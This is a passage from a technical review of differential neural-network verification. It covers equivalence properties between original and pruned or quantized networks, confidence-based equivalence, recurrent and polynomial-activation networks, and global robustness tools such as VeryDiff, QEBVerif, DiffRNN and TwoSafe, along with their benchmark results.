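Neither ε-equivalence nor agreement on the predicted class implies the other. Suppose a network f has one input x in [−1, 1] and two classes. Its score for class A is max(0, 2.1x), and its score for class B is always 1. Rounding 2.1 to 2 gives a modified network f' whose score for A is max(0, 2x). No score changes by more than 0.1, so the two networks are ε-equivalent for every ε above 0.1. But f switches from B to A at x ≈ 0.476, while f' switches at x = 0.5. At x = 0.49, the score for A is 1.03 in f and 0.98 in f', so f predicts A and f' predicts B.

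Conversely, if f' multiplies both of f's scores by 10, the two networks always choose the same class, yet the score for A at x = 1 rises from 2.1 to 21.

The distinction also matters on real benchmarks. Teuber and colleagues found MNIST problems on which VeryDiff's results for the two properties differed.

### Slightly fewer proofs with difference tracking

VeryDiff's differential zonotopes had raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs on MNIST by factors of 15 and 4.6. Teuber and colleagues repeated the comparison for top-1 equivalence, again with a two-minute limit. They either let every pixel vary by up to 5 grey levels or let up to 21 pixels take any value.

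| Modified MNIST networks | Problems | Proofs with difference tracking | Proofs without | Counterexamples with | Counterexamples without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of neurons removed | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 |
| 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 |

Difference tracking reduced the number of proofs by about 1% in the first group and 2% in the second. The median speedup was 0.8 in both groups, which is a slowdown. Slower passes leave time for fewer splits, which would explain the lost proofs and counterexamples.

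The difference bounds didn't help because they can't rule out a change of class near a decision boundary, where f switches between classes. Suppose f chooses class k, and let its margin m be the score for k minus the highest other score. Let m' be the margin of class k in f'. Top-1 equivalence requires m' ≥ 0 wherever m ≥ 0, but a difference bound shows only that m' ≥ m − a for some number a. Near the boundary, m is close to 0, so the bound allows m' to be negative however small a is, unless a is exactly 0.

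If no boundary crosses the region, f chooses the same class throughout, and the proof only has to show that f' chooses it too. A verifier can often do this by bounding each network on its own. Many of the MNIST regions are probably like this, since each surrounds a single test image. That would explain how VeryDiff could prove so many problems without tracking differences.

### How far the limitation reaches

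Teuber and colleagues call this "a fundamental limitation of Differential Verification in general", whatever kind of bound a tool uses. Their experiments cover only zonotopes, so the wider claim depends on their argument. Top-1 equivalence requires a margin of at least 0 in both networks. They argue that if the difference bound extends below 0, knowing that f meets this requirement cannot show that f' does.

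The argument is sound when the bound is a fixed numerical range, but it fails for some bounds that depend on the input, because a difference can be 0 at the boundary and negative elsewhere in the region.

Suppose f' multiplies both scores in the one-input example by 1.1. Let m and m' now be the score for A minus the score for B in f and f', so that m' = 1.1m. The difference, m' − m = 0.1m, ranges over [−0.1, 0.11]. A tool that uses only this range cannot rule out m' = −0.1 when m = 0. VeryDiff's zonotopes preserve the relation m' = 1.1m, and applying the tool's rules by hand proves top-1 equivalence in one pass. Without the difference zonotope, the ReLU errors in f and f' are independent variables, and the same check allows m' to be as low as about −1.2 when m is at least 0.

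Difference tracking can therefore help with top-1 equivalence, contrary to the general claim, but such cases should be rare. Pruning or rounding almost always moves the decision boundary at least slightly. If the boundary moves inside the region, the networks predict different classes for some inputs there, so top-1 equivalence is false.

A difference bound can also help in a region that no decision boundary crosses. If f's margin is at least 2 throughout the region and the margin of f' differs from it by at most 0.5, f' must choose the same class. But f' is nearly the same network as f, so bounding its margin directly will usually work about as well. The gain should be larger when one network is much harder to analyse than the other. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proposes verifying a pruned network, which has fewer variables,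 and using a bound on the output difference to extend the guarantee to the original.

The practical conclusion of Teuber and colleagues therefore holds for most compressed networks, even though the argument doesn't rule out every kind of difference bound.

### Requiring agreement only where the original is confident

Their solution is to leave out the inputs near the boundary. Many classifiers convert their scores z₁, …, zₙ into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class k the confidence

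e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

A network's confidences in the classes are positive and add up to 1. For a threshold δ of at least 0.5 and less than 1, Teuber and colleagues call f' δ-top-1 equivalent to f if the two networks choose the same class on every input where f's confidence in some class is at least δ. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) had already used confidence this way for a single network, requiring the network to keep its class under small input changes only when it was confident.

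A high confidence guarantees a margin between the scores. If class k has a confidence of at least δ, multiplying out the fraction gives

(1 − δ)e^(zₖ) ≥ δ · (the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all other classes j).

Every term in the sum is positive, so the inequality also holds for each rival class j alone: (1 − δ)e^(zₖ) ≥ δe^(zⱼ). Taking logarithms gives

zₖ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

Call the right-hand side t. At δ = 0.9 it is ln 9, or about 2.2.

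If no score changes by more than ε, the top score can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2ε. An output difference below t/2 therefore guarantees the same class, while a difference of exactly t/2 could produce a tie. At δ = 0.9, t/2 is 1.1.

| δ | Margin t | Allowed change in each score | Lowest confidence that a margin of t permits with five classes |
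|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 | 0.996 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 16.12 | 8.06 | 0.9999996 |

If softmax turns the scores into confidences, a proof of ε-equivalence for all scores also guarantees that the two networks predict the same class wherever f's confidence is at least 1/(1 + e^(−2ε)). For ε = 1, the tolerance in the MNIST benchmarks, this threshold is about 0.88. VeryDiff's ε-equivalence proofs on MNIST therefore already guarantee that the networks predict the same digit wherever f's confidence reaches that threshold.

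The last column of the table shows a drawback of replacing softmax with a margin. The two conditions are equivalent for two classes, but with more classes a margin of t doesn't ensure a confidence of δ, because several other classes can score close to the top one. With five classes and δ = 0.9, the verifier also has to prove agreement for some inputs on which f is only 69% confident. The proof then covers more inputs than necessary and is harder to obtain. At δ = 0.5 the margin is 0, so the check becomes ordinary top-1 equivalence.

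This approximation is still tighter than the one in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties*, which replaces softmax with a curve of 35 straight segments. For n classes, the error bound in that paper is (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² plus a term for the segments. With five classes, this lowers the threshold by at least 0.33 for any δ, whereas the margin condition lowers it by 0.21 at δ = 0.9 and by 0.03 at δ = 0.99.

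A verifier can search for the lowest threshold that works instead of choosing one in advance. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) compares a network with every network that the same training would produce if one data point were missing. Its tool, LUCID, looks for the largest margin, over all possible inputs, at which the original network disagrees with any of the others. Above that margin, the predicted class reveals nothing about whether a particular person's data was in the training set, so LUCID returns the class unchanged. LUCID adds random noise when the margin is smaller. In a two-class example with 7,000 training points, the largest margins were 6.6 for one class and 15 for the other.

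LUCID also bounds the differences between paired neurons and adds these bounds as constraints to an optimization problem. If the difference for a pair is very small, LUCID models one of the two ReLUs exactly and approximates the other with straight lines. This gives the solver one fewer on/off choice to consider, and it loses little precision because the difference bound keeps the approximated neuron close to the exact one.

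### The linear program

The simple test assumes that the winner's score falls and a rival's rises by the full ε on the same input, which is often impossible. For example, if f' adds 3 to every score, ε has to exceed 3, but no margin changes.

VeryDiff avoids this assumption by solving a linear program for each pair of classes k and j. The unknowns are the zonotope variables, each between −1 and 1. The program maximizes

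f'ⱼ − f'ₖ

subject to two conditions:

- fₖ ≥ fₗ + t for every other class l, so f prefers k by the required margin.
- f' = f + the difference, with the expressions from all three zonotopes.

If the maximum is 0 or less, f' never scores j above k where f confidently predicts k. If this holds for every pair, VeryDiff has proved the property for the region. Five classes require 20 programs and ten require 90, but programs for the same k share their constraints, so the solver can reuse earlier work.

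If the maximum is positive, VeryDiff runs both networks on the input the program returns and splits the region if they agree there.

In the first one-input example, with weights 2.1 and 2, the networks disagree only where f's margin is below 0.05. The methods can be compared by the smallest margin at which a single pass proves agreement:

| Method | Smallest margin t | Confidence δ |
|---|---|---|
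| Linear program with the difference zonotope | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Simple test | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Linear program without the difference zonotope | 1.1 | 0.75 |

The linear program does better than the simple test because it uses the fact that the score for B never changes. The difference zonotope lets the single pass cover almost every input on which the networks agree. Without it, the proof is nearly useless, because f's margin reaches 1.1 only at x = 1.

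### Particle jets at CERN

Teuber and colleagues tested confidence-based equivalence on networks that sort particle jets (sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider) into five classes. The collider produces far more data than ordinary computers can process, so custom hardware has to discard most of it in real time. A network for this purpose must be very small and fast, which makes pruning attractive.

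The experiments used four networks with 16 inputs. Three had two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons, and the fourth had four hidden layers of 20. Removing 10 to 50% of the neurons and training each result for another 0.1 or 1 epoch gave 40 modified networks. Each was tested on five input regions, from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations of the normalized inputs, and with eight thresholds, from δ = 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷. This gave 1,600 queries, each with a 10-minute limit.

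VeryDiff refuted 1,427 of the 1,600 queries, or 89%, partly because many of the modified networks were inaccurate. The originals were about 75% accurate, but 17 of the 40 modified networks scored below 57%. Even if VeryDiff refuted all 680 queries on those 17, it must also have refuted at least 747 of the 920 queries on the other 23, which were all at least 73.8% accurate. Again, a modified network could be nearly as accurate as the original and still confidently disagree with it somewhere in the region.

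Of the remaining 173 queries, VeryDiff proved 77. Teuber and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, on combined networks, and it proved 18. On queries that both tools proved, VeryDiff's median speedup was about 325-fold.

VeryDiff proved 77 queries with the difference zonotope and 73 without it, including 70 that it proved both ways. Even without the difference zonotope, it proved four times as many queries as α,β-CROWN, so most of its lead must come from something other than tracking differences, such as its fast passes and its way of splitting the input region.

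Of the 10 queries that only one version proved, those proved only with the difference zonotope had a threshold δ from 0.9 to 0.9999, while those proved only without it had δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. On queries that both versions proved, the speedup from difference tracking reached 677× at δ = 0.99 and declined as δ approached 1.

The gain fades at the low end because the required margin approaches 0 and the property becomes top-1 equivalence. At the high end, the required margin is so large that even loose separate bounds can show that f' keeps the class, as they do at t = 1.1 in the one-input example. Few inputs reach such a margin, so there is also less to prove, and the difference zonotope mostly adds computation.

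Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the gain is largest at a threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.9. They tested no threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, so their experiment cannot locate the peak.

### Relying on the original's confidence

The guarantee depends on f's own confidence, which can be high even when f is wrong. If f is 99% confident in a wrong class, the property requires f' to predict that class too. Teuber and colleagues reply that f is the trusted reference, including its confidence. This is reasonable, since ε-equivalence also preserves f's mistakes.

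The reply is less convincing about which inputs the proof covers. If f is below 90% confidence everywhere in the region, every f' is 0.9-top-1 equivalent to it, so the proof guarantees nothing. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. In a two-class network, multiplying the scores by 10 raises a confidence of 60% to 98% without changing any decision.

Calibration adjusts a network so that, say, its 90% confident answers are right 90% of the time. This makes the threshold easier to interpret but does not guarantee that many inputs will meet it. A calibrated network with 75% accuracy has an average confidence of 75%. If it has five classes, its confidence in the predicted class is never below 20%, so at least a fifth of its inputs must have confidence below 90%. A developer can measure the actual share on test data, and a proof at a given δ means little without that figure.

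SimCert, Li and colleagues' tool, allows rare exceptions anywhere in the region, whereas confidence-based equivalence allows them only where the original network has low confidence, which is where a change of class would usually matter least.

In deployment, however, only f' may be running, so nobody can check whether f would have been confident. LUCID doesn't have this problem, because it checks the margin of the network it deploys. A proof of ε-equivalence also avoids it, because the simple test works in both directions. If f' chooses a class by a margin of at least 2ε, f must choose that class too.

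## Quantized, polynomial and recurrent networks, and one network on two inputs

The difference formula for weighted sums, W'd + (W' − W)h + (b' − b), applies to networks f and f' that differ only in their weights and biases. But a fully quantized network also rounds the values that pass between its layers, and a network converted to run on encrypted data uses polynomials as its activation functions. Either change can make the two networks disagree even if their weights are identical, so a sound bound needs an extra term at every layer.

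### Rounding the activations

The 16-bit copies in the standard benchmarks have rounded weights but still compute with ordinary floating-point numbers. Small devices often round the activations too, because integer arithmetic uses much less energy. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, stores all of a network's weights and data as 8-bit integers. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extends differential verification to networks with both weights and activations rounded.

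A hidden neuron in the quantized network f' stores its value as a whole number of steps. With F fractional bits, each step is 2⁻ᶠ, so two fractional bits give steps of 0.25. The neuron rounds its weighted sum to the nearest step, then clamps the result to the range from 0 to t, the largest storable number. With four bits in total, two of them fractional, t is 15 steps, or 3.75.

Rounding moves the weighted sum by at most half a step, ξ = 2⁻ᶠ/2. The difference before the activation is therefore

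W'd + (W' − W)h + (b' − b) ± ξ.

The last term does not depend on the weights, so it remains even if W' = W and d = 0. It appears at every hidden layer, but not at the output, where f' does not round.

The two networks can also differ at the input. In Zhang and colleagues' small example, each input is a whole number k from 0 to 15. The original network receives k/15, while in the quantized network the same k represents k/16, so the difference between the inputs is k/16 − k/15 = −k/240.

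| Neuron | Weights in f | Weights in f' |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | 1.2, −0.2 | 1.25, −0.25 |
| Second hidden neuron | −0.7, 0.8 | −0.75, 0.75 |
| Output | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Let the first input range from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9. In f these become [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6]. The difference before the first hidden neuron's activation has three parts:

- inherited difference: 1.25 · [−0.05, −0.025] − 0.25 · [−0.0375, −0.0125] = [−0.059, −0.022]
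- fresh difference: 0.05 · [0.4, 0.8] − 0.05 · [0.2, 0.6] = [−0.01, 0.03]
- rounding: [−0.125, 0.125].

They add up to [−0.194, 0.133], and rounding contributes three quarters of the width. At the output, QEBVerif's interval is [−0.245, 0.118]. Subtracting the two networks' separate ranges gives about [−0.354, 0.330], which is less than twice as wide. Without the rounding term, QEBVerif's calculation would give about [−0.123, −0.006], so rounding removes much of the advantage of tracking differences.

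A tool that ignored the rounding error could reach a false conclusion. When the inputs are 9 and 6, f outputs 0.192 and f' outputs 0.125, a difference of −0.067. If f' rounded only its weights, the difference would stay within 0.045 for all nine inputs within one step of that point. A proof of ε-equivalence for ε = 0.05 would then hold for this partly quantized network, even though the network that actually runs exceeds the bound at (9, 6).

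Clamping raises the number of cases from nine in ReluDiff to 18. The range of a neuron in f' can lie entirely below 0, between 0 and t, or above t, or it can cross 0, t or both. Each of these six possibilities combines with the three for a ReLU neuron in f. Clamping can also increase the difference between the two neurons, which is impossible when both networks use ReLU. Suppose the original neuron's input n lies in [3, 4], d lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and t is 3.75. At n = 4 and d = 0, the ReLU returns 4 and the clamp returns 3.75. The rule for this case is z = min(d, t − n), which gives [−0.25, 0.1].

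After applying the rule for the case, QEBVerif intersects the result with the interval obtained by subtracting the two neurons' ranges. The difference bound at a neuron is therefore never wider than bounding the two neurons separately would make it at that point. VeryDiff's ε-equivalence check lacks this safeguard.

Adding ξ as a constant at every neuron makes the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the analysis, which keeps DeepPoly-style symbolic bounds on the differences. It is usually more accurate than the interval version, but slower.

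### Handing the remaining problems to an exact solver

When its bound is too loose, QEBVerif translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program instead of splitting the input region. Such a program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable records whether a ReLU is on, and a whole-number variable holds a rounded activation, so the program describes both networks exactly. An off-the-shelf solver then searches for an input on which the outputs differ by at least ε. If there is none, the property holds, which makes the combined method complete.

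The first stage still helps the solver, because its ranges for individual neurons show which ReLUs are stable and need no 0-or-1 variable. QEBVerif also adds the difference bound for every pair of hidden neurons as a constraint. These constraints exclude no real behaviour of the two networks, but they let the solver discard impossible combinations sooner. Zhang and colleagues found them very helpful on hard problems, even though they make the program larger.

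The experiments used ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, including inputs and outputs, and 4 to 10 bits for weights and activations. The property concerned only the score of the class that f predicts. Both versions of the difference analysis gave much tighter bounds than subtracting separately computed ranges, and proved many more problems without the solver. The solver then settled many of the remaining problems.

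The bounds also became tighter as the number of bits increased. This fits the formula for ξ, in which each extra fractional bit halves the rounding term. Going from 4 to 10 bits makes that term 64 times smaller if all six extra bits are fractional.

Because the inputs are whole numbers, each region contains finitely many points. If each of five inputs can move by up to three steps in either direction, there are only 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations, and running both networks on all of them would be a simple alternative to a proof. With 784 pixels there are 7⁷⁸⁴ combinations, which is too many to run, so a proof is the only option.

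### Polynomial activations for encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a network on encrypted data without decrypting it. CKKS, the standard scheme for neural networks, supports only addition, multiplication and array rotation, so the server cannot compute a ReLU. Developers replace the ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it over the range of inputs they expect. Here f and f' have the same weights but different activation functions.

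A polynomial that fits well inside its range usually diverges quickly outside it. If one neuron leaves its range, the values in later layers can become too large for the encryption scheme to represent, which makes the result meaningless. The server can't detect this overflow because it has access only to encrypted numbers.

Developers usually choose the ranges by running the network on sample data. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* tests how safe this is. With ranges sampled from MNIST, 5.2% of the images in USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, caused an overflow. Rotations, shifts and slight noise, chosen to provoke overflows, raised the rate to 12.3%. On the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, rotations of up to 17 degrees and slight noise caused overflows on 46.7% of images, so the encrypted network could classify at most 53.3% of the altered images correctly.

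Proved ranges prevent overflows, and a differential proof also depends on them because the limit on a polynomial's error holds only inside its range. The ranges have to be valid for the polynomial network, whose values differ from the original's after the first activation. The paper's tool therefore builds that network one layer at a time. It treats each earlier polynomial as the original activation plus a bounded error, which allows α-CROWN, a single-network verifier, to compute the next layer's ranges. It then fits a polynomial to the activation over each neuron's range and computes E, the largest error of the fit.

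VeryDiff then bounds the difference between the two finished networks. Since W' = W, only the inherited difference Wd enters each activation. Write σ for the original activation and p for the polynomial. The difference after the activation is z = p(n') − σ(n), and adding and subtracting σ(n') gives

z = (p(n') − σ(n')) + (σ(n') − σ(n)).

The first bracket lies in [−E, E]. The second compares one activation function at two inputs, which is the usual problem, so the tool can apply the usual kind of bound and widen it by E on each side. E has the same role as ξ in a quantized network.

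For a smooth activation whose slope stays between s₁ and s₂, the second bracket lies between s₁d and s₂d. ReLU's slopes are 0 and 1, so the limits are 0 and d. The paper takes sloped lines for general slopes from RaVeN and makes them parallel, as zonotopes require. The offsets in the paper's theorem contain a sign error. With slopes between 0 and 1 and d in [−1, 3], the printed upper line is 2.5 at d = 3, where the difference can be 3. The error may be only in the text, since the decomposition above is sound. For ReLU, the tool uses a separate rule from an earlier program, ZonoPoly.

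The new rule matters because smooth activations are much easier to approximate. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As the polynomial's degree grows, the error of the best fit falls exponentially for GELU, but only in inverse proportion to the degree for ReLU, which has a corner at 0. The effect on the proved output differences is large:

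| Network | Neurons | Degree | Sampled outputs of the GELU network | Proved difference, ReLU | Proved difference, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 96 | 27 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.000004 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 2.93 | 0.0003 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 1,536 | 119 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 3,128 | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 111 | 18.6 |
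| Aircraft component lifetime, larger network | 10,300 | 119 | 0.4 to 615.8 | 69 | 9.3 |

These bounds hold for the whole input space, which for MNIST means every possible 28 × 28 image. The earlier benchmarks covered small regions around test images. The scores of the four-layer GELU network change by at most about 0.0003, so the polynomial version outputs the same digit whenever the original's top score exceeds the second-highest by more than about 0.0006.

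The CIFAR-10 bound is far weaker. It guarantees that both networks choose the same class only when the margin is at least about 37, which is more than the entire span of the sampled scores. The two networks, with accuracies of 77.3% and 75.1%, agree much better in practice than the bound guarantees.

The network with 10,300 neurons estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. Li and colleagues ran NeuroDiff on a CIFAR-10 network of about the same size (10,240 neurons), but this one is convolutional. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums that reuse the same weights at different positions, so the formula for the linear step applies unchanged. The proved difference of 9.3 is about 1.5% of the output range.

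Stronger range analysis helped much less than changing the activation function. On the four-layer MNIST network with ReLU, the new method's bounds were about 1.2 times tighter than those of ZonoPoly, which computes its ranges with zonotopes alone. Switching to GELU made the bound on that architecture at least 1,000 times tighter at degree 100. Fitting a separate polynomial to each neuron, instead of one per layer, tightened the bounds by a further factor of at least 18 on MNIST and 4.7 on the smaller of the two component-lifetime networks.

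All the tested networks were trained with penalties on large weights, which keep the ranges narrow, so networks trained in the usual way would probably get worse bounds. The proofs also leave out the random noise that encryption adds, which the paper only measured in sample runs. That noise was mostly far smaller than the approximation error.

### Differences that accumulate over time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of values, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), in *DiffRNN*, extend difference bounds to such networks. In the simplest kind, the new state is

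hₜ = σ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b),

where xₜ is the current item and σ is usually the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ), or tanh. Over a sequence of T items, this acts like a network with T layers that all use the same weights and each receive a new input. The difference before the activation is

W'dₜ₋₁ + (W' − W)hₜ₋₁ + (U' − U)xₜ + (b' − b).

Both networks start in the same state, so d₀ = 0. After that, the same weight changes create a fresh difference at every step.

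Whether these differences keep growing depends on the weights and the activation. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so it shrinks every difference at least fourfold. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's weights in W' add up to at most s, and the fresh difference per step is at most c. The largest difference then satisfies

dₜ ≤ (s · dₜ₋₁ + c)/4.

If s is below 4, the difference never exceeds c/(4 − s), however long the sequence is. If s is above 4, the bound on the difference grows exponentially with the length. The slope of tanh can reach 1, so its threshold is s = 1.

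DiffRNN uses a more precise rule for each neuron to bound z = σ(n + d) − σ(n), where n and d lie in known ranges. Since σ is increasing, z is highest at the largest d and lowest at the smallest d. For a fixed positive d, z is greatest at n = −d/2, where the interval from n to n + d is centred on the steepest part of the curve, and decreases on either side. If the range of n includes −d/2, the maximum is there, and otherwise it is at the nearest end. The minimum is always at one of the two ends. For negative d, the rules for the maximum and minimum are swapped. The two bounds, two signs of d and three positions of the range of n relative to −d/2 make 12 cases, each with a formula that needs no search.

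For example, let n lie in [−2, 2] and d in [−0.1, 0.1]. The rule gives [−0.025, 0.025], while subtracting the separate ranges gives [−0.77, 0.77], about 31 times wider. If n lies in [3, 5] instead, z is at most 0.0043 because the curve is nearly flat there. The rule thus accounts for how little of the difference a saturated neuron passes on. ReLU does not saturate for large positive inputs, so it has no similar effect there.

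The results are constants, as in ReluDiff, so differences that reach a neuron along several paths cannot cancel.

LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are harder, because they multiply computed values. A gate, which is a sigmoid between 0 and 1, multiplies a stored value to determine how much of it to keep. Adding and subtracting works for products too. If a' and b' are the modified network's versions of a and b, then

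a'b' − ab = a'(b' − b) + (a' − a)b.

A gate a' is never negative, so the expression increases with b' − b, which removes one of four variables. DiffRNN searches numerically for the extremes over the other three during the analysis. This search can miss the true maximum, so DiffRNN checks each bound with dReal, a solver that can prove statements about non-linear functions, and widens the bound until dReal confirms it. Transformer attention layers also multiply computed values, so a differential verifier for transformers needs rules for products.

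Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested DiffRNN on 12 feed-forward networks with sigmoid or tanh, 12 simple recurrent networks and 6 LSTMs, all trained on MNIST or HAR. The modified networks had 16-bit weights. They compared DiffRNN with POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, which they applied to a combined network. When f' was an exact copy of f, POPQORN could not prove a bound below 2 on the difference, while DiffRNN could prove any positive bound ε. In a small example with two neurons, two time steps and weights rounded to whole numbers, POPQORN bounded the difference within [−1.91, 1.93] and DiffRNN within [−0.34, 0.54].

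Across all the benchmarks, DiffRNN was 2.73 times more accurate on average and 60% faster. That is a small gain for such a slight change in the weights. One reason may be that sigmoid and tanh outputs stay within ranges of width 1 and 2, so separate bounds cannot grow from layer to layer as they do with ReLU. DiffRNN also cannot split a problem, so it returns "unknown" if its first bound is too loose.

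### One network, two inputs

Difference bounds can also compare two runs of one network, as in SABRE, with d starting at the difference between the two inputs.

Earlier work that compared one network's runs on two inputs tracked differences inside the network. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) describes two ways to encode two copies of a network as constraints. The basic encoding links the copies only at their inputs and outputs. The interleaving encoding adds two variables for each hidden neuron, one for the difference between the copies before the ReLU and one for the difference after it.

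RaVeN, published in 2024 by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, checks whether one perturbation, added to every input in a fixed set, can make the network misclassify all of them. For two inputs a and b and a perturbation v, the difference between the perturbed inputs is (b + v) − (a + v) = b − a, so it starts as a known constant whatever v is.

TwoSafe, a tool by Athavale and colleagues, proves global robustness, which means that any two inputs at most η apart in each coordinate get the same class, provided the network is confident. The confidence condition is needed because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different classes, however close they are.

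TwoSafe reuses VeryDiff's rules for weighted sums and ReLUs, but needs a new starting point. Let x and x' be two values of one input, each in [0, 1], with η = 0.1. The zonotopes for x, x' and d = x' − x have to describe exactly the permitted pairs. Athavale and colleagues show why several obvious choices fail:

- Writing both x and x' as 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and setting d = 0.1e₂ is unsound, because x and x' are then always equal.
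- Giving x and x' independent variables and subtracting them allows differences from −1 to 1, ten times too many.
- Keeping those independent variables but setting d = 0.1e₃ is sound, but d then shares no variables with x or x', so nothing can cancel when later steps combine them.
- Setting x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x' = x + 0.1e₂ is sound, but x' then ranges over [−0.1, 1.1], and the tool may report violations at inputs that cannot occur.

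TwoSafe divides the perturbation equally between the two inputs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

x' = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

d = 0.05e₃ − 0.05e₂.

The shared variable e₁ moves both inputs together, and the other two variables each move one input up to 0.05 from the common point. Both inputs range over exactly [0, 1], and d ranges over [−0.1, 0.1]. Every permitted pair has a suitable common point, usually its midpoint. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that the encoding includes every permitted pair and no others. The encoding triples the number of input variables, from 561 to 1,683 on HAR.

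Applying the rules by hand to their small network, whose hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), gives these bounds on the change in the output:

| η | True range | With the difference zonotope | Subtracting the two runs' zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [−0.2, 0.2] | [−0.3, 0.3] | [−0.7, 0.7] |
| 0.01 | [−0.02, 0.02] | [−0.03, 0.03] | [−0.52, 0.52] |

The gain grows from about 2 to 17 as the inputs get closer, just as it does for two networks when their weights get closer.

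TwoSafe splits the range of a zonotope variable rather than the input range itself. When it halves the range of e₁, both inputs lie in [0, 0.55] in one half and in [0.45, 1] in the other. These ranges overlap by η, so every permitted pair lies within at least one half. If TwoSafe cut the input range at 0.5 and checked each half separately, it would never check the pair 0.49 and 0.52.

### What TwoSafe proved

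TwoSafe checks two versions of the property. The strict version requires the network to give both inputs the same class whenever it is confident on either one. The weak version, which Athavale and colleagues introduced, requires this only when the network is confident on both. Suppose the network calls an image a dog with 95% confidence, then calls it a cat with 60% confidence after a small change. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this violates the strict version but not the weak one. The weak version is reasonable for a system that rejects low-confidence answers or passes them to a person.

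The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version within two hours. A lower threshold gives a stronger guarantee, and 0.6 was the lowest tested.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | η | Strict version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam prediction | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle jets | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
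| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The HAR proofs cover the entire normalized input space, and η = 0.01 is 1/200 of each input's range. The earlier tool from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* verified only the bar exam network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

Part of TwoSafe's lead comes from its tighter treatment of softmax. Athavale and colleagues did not run TwoSafe without the difference zonotope, so the results don't show how much of the lead comes from tracking differences.

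The difficulty of a proof had little to do with the number of inputs. TwoSafe needed no splits for any of its HAR proofs and finished each in under 13 seconds. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, the weak version took 2,838 splits at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6. The ACAS Xu network has six layers, so errors can grow more. Training the HAR network with a penalty on large weights also helped.

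The ACAS Xu result is also the least global of the four, because three of the five inputs are restricted to narrow ranges and the proof covers only that part of the input space. The proof may also hold trivially, if the network never reaches the confidence threshold there. TwoSafe found inputs that reach the threshold for the other three networks but none for ACAS Xu, although it checked only the centres of the zonotopes it had already computed.

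## General verifiers as rivals, and the limits of the proofs

A differential verifier handles only one kind of problem, and someone has to write and maintain it. General verifiers have more users and developers, and they can analyse f and f' as one combined network. If they prove ε-equivalence about as well, there is little reason to build a specialised tool.

Habeeb and Prabhakar argue for general tools in *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (NASA Formal Methods Symposium, 2024). They reduce the ε-equivalence of two networks to a question about which outputs a single network can reach, which many existing tools can answer. They compared several of these tools with algorithms designed for ε-equivalence and found benefits to their approach.

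Combined networks are also more flexible, because the two networks being compared can differ in depth. *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) builds the connecting parts from ordinary ReLU neurons. The absolute difference between a and b, for example, is max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a). A ReLU leaves non-negative values unchanged, so extra layers that carry these values forward can make the shallower network as deep as the other. This padding would create large weight differences for a differential verifier, but a general verifier never subtracts the weights.

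### How a general verifier closes the gap

The strongest general verifier is α,β-CROWN, whose development is led by a team at the University of Illinois. It places two lines around each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input n can be positive or negative. The lower line can be αn for any α between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts α at every neuron to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, often by the sign of a neuron's input.

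In the small network of Athavale and colleagues, bounding with parallel lines gave a computed difference of [−0.5, 0.5] between two copies of the same unstable neuron. Adjusting the slopes does not narrow this interval, because the lines already have the best slope, α = 1/2.

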